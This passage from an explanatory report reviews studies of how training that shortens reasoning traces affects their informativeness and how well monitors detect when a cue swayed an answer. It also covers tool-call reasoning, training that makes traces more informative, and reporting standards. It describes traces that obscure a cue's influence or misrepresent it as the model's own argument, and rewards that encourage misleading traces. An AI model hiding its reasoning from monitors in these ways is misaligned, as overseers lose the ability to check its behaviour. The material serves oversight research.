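| Model and method | Reduction in trace length | Gain before training | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, GLP | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
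| Qwen3-8B, GLP | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 conditions. Nine of the 15 used L1, because the researchers ran each L1 model with three token targets, and the gain fell significantly in at least eight of those nine. ThinkPrune shortened the traces of Qwen3-8B by 42% and those of Olmo3-7B by 29% without reducing the gain. So the result depends heavily on how the training shortens the trace. GLP had opposite effects on two models from the same family.

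Most of the losses came from less consistent answers, because a trace can't help an observer predict answers that vary by chance from run to run. Before training, Olmo3-7B diagnosed diabetes in every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and in only 1% of the others. After L1 training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered "yes" in 91% of runs for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. In its traces, the model still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but the gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

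Such a trace might accurately explain the answer it accompanies and still be a poor guide to the answer for the next patient. Across the 15 conditions, changes in the gain correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). Brevity could still be a cause, because shorter reasoning may have made the answers less consistent.

The researchers also tested whether a monitor reading the trace could detect when a cue had influenced the answer. They scored the monitor with a measure from Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), which multiplies the share of influenced answers the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced answers it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags every answer scores zero.

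On FACE-Eval's cues about a user's preferences, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some traces were 70% shorter. On cues in medical questions, such as a remark that most colleagues favour a wrong diagnosis, most trained models lost 0.1 or less. But with L1's smallest target, 512 tokens, all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

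The shorter traces obscured the cue's influence in two ways. In Qwen3-8B with the 512-token target, the monitor classified 40% of responses giving the cued answer as having ignored the cue, up from 6% before training. In Qwen3-4B, the share of cases in which the model mentioned the colleagues but presented their opinion as agreeing with its own clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%.

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues argue that length relative to the original model's traces matters more than the number of tokens. Olmo3-7B with L1's smallest target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. The two also differ in model and training method, so Qwen3-4B with L1 provides better evidence. Its score fell little when the prompt allowed 3,000 tokens and progressively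 more with smaller targets. The trained weights were the same each time, so an instruction in the prompt can also change how much a trace discloses.

### Reasoning before a tool call

How much an agent writes before checking the carrier's status may depend on its training examples, so a paragraph is not necessarily a sign of more deliberation than a single line. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text on three sets of 2,000 examples. The examples showed how to use two tools, one that enlarges part of an image and one that runs code. A quarter of each set used no tools, and the rest differed in how many calls they contained.

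All three versions then had the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers.

| Calls in each tool-using example | Reasoning tokens before each call, in the examples | Runs using a tool before reinforcement learning | Runs using a tool afterwards | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 623 | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| 2–3 | 302 | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% |
| 4 or more | 161 | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% |

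The versions ended up almost equally accurate, but one used a tool in three quarters of its runs and another in about one in twenty. They used tools at different rates because they had learned from different examples, but a reader comparing their logs might wrongly conclude that the second was more confident in its reading of the images.

The researchers explain the change in tool use with a simplified model of the training. If $I$ is the share of runs that use a tool, $C$ the accuracy of those runs and $D$ the accuracy of the rest, tool use changes at the rate

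$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

When runs with tools succeed less often than runs without them, $C - D$ is negative and the model gradually stops calling tools. The version trained on the most calls fits this pattern. Before reinforcement learning, it answered correctly 43.5% of the time with tools available and 63.5% without them, so its frequent calls were a poor sign that it needed information.

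Hu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning before a call helps a model learn when a tool is useful. Their first comparison can't establish this, because the examples were about equally long overall, so those with more calls had less reasoning before each one. They then kept only the many-call examples with the most reasoning per call, holding the total amount of training text roughly constant. A model trained on the top quarter, measured by tokens, was more accurate on all five test sets than one trained on the full set, and the filtering also beat a random selection. The chosen examples may have been better in other ways, but this is stronger evidence that the reasoning itself matters.

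Reinforcement learning also changed how much the models wrote. Among runs that still used tools, average reasoning before the first call rose from 306 to 391 tokens in the middle version and from 266 to 385 in the version trained on the most calls. Some of that rise could come from a change in which questions led to a tool call. The study didn't test whether the text explained the call, so the longer reasoning isn't necessarily more informative.

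### Training that makes traces more informative

Training can also make traces more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional training stage that rewards a model for traces with high mutual information with its output. Mutual information is the average amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. If reading the trace always leaves the observer 90% sure of the output, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

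The method made traces easier to monitor in three models where earlier training had done the opposite, including one trained to write compressed traces. In models that had not been made harder to monitor, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the trace more relevant to the final answer. But mutual information measures only how well one variable predicts another, so a trace could score highly without disclosing what led to the answer.

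Rewards applied to a trace can make it more or less informative. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* tests a framework for telling helpful rewards from harmful ones. In one task, a model tracks a series of coin flips to find the coin's final state. Rewarding text that tracks the coin's state can improve both the trace and the answer, because the model can use that text to work out the answer. Rewarding the model for leaving out information it still uses encourages a misleading trace.

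### What a study has to report

A result about traces holds for a particular model, task and training regime, so a study has to report all three. It has to give the exact model version, not just the family, because GLP improved the traces of one Qwen3 model and worsened those of another. The reasoning effort and any token limit in the prompt also matter.

The most useful figure to report about a task is the model's accuracy with and without written reasoning. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the model needed the trace or just tended to write one. Studies of agents should also report whether the model chose its own tool calls, because findings from quiz questions may not carry over. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* points out that developers may train models for tool use and for mathematical reasoning in separate pipelines, which could give the two kinds of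 trace quite different properties.

The training regime is the hardest to report. A study should state whether any reward depended on the content or length of the trace, and what examples of reasoning and tool use the model learned from. Researchers who train their own models can report this, but outsiders testing a commercial model usually can't. They can only give the version and date, say that the training is unknown, and repeat the test when the provider releases an update. A developer who moves the parcel agent to a cheaper model trained to write less would also have to repeat the test, even if both models predict deliveries equally well.
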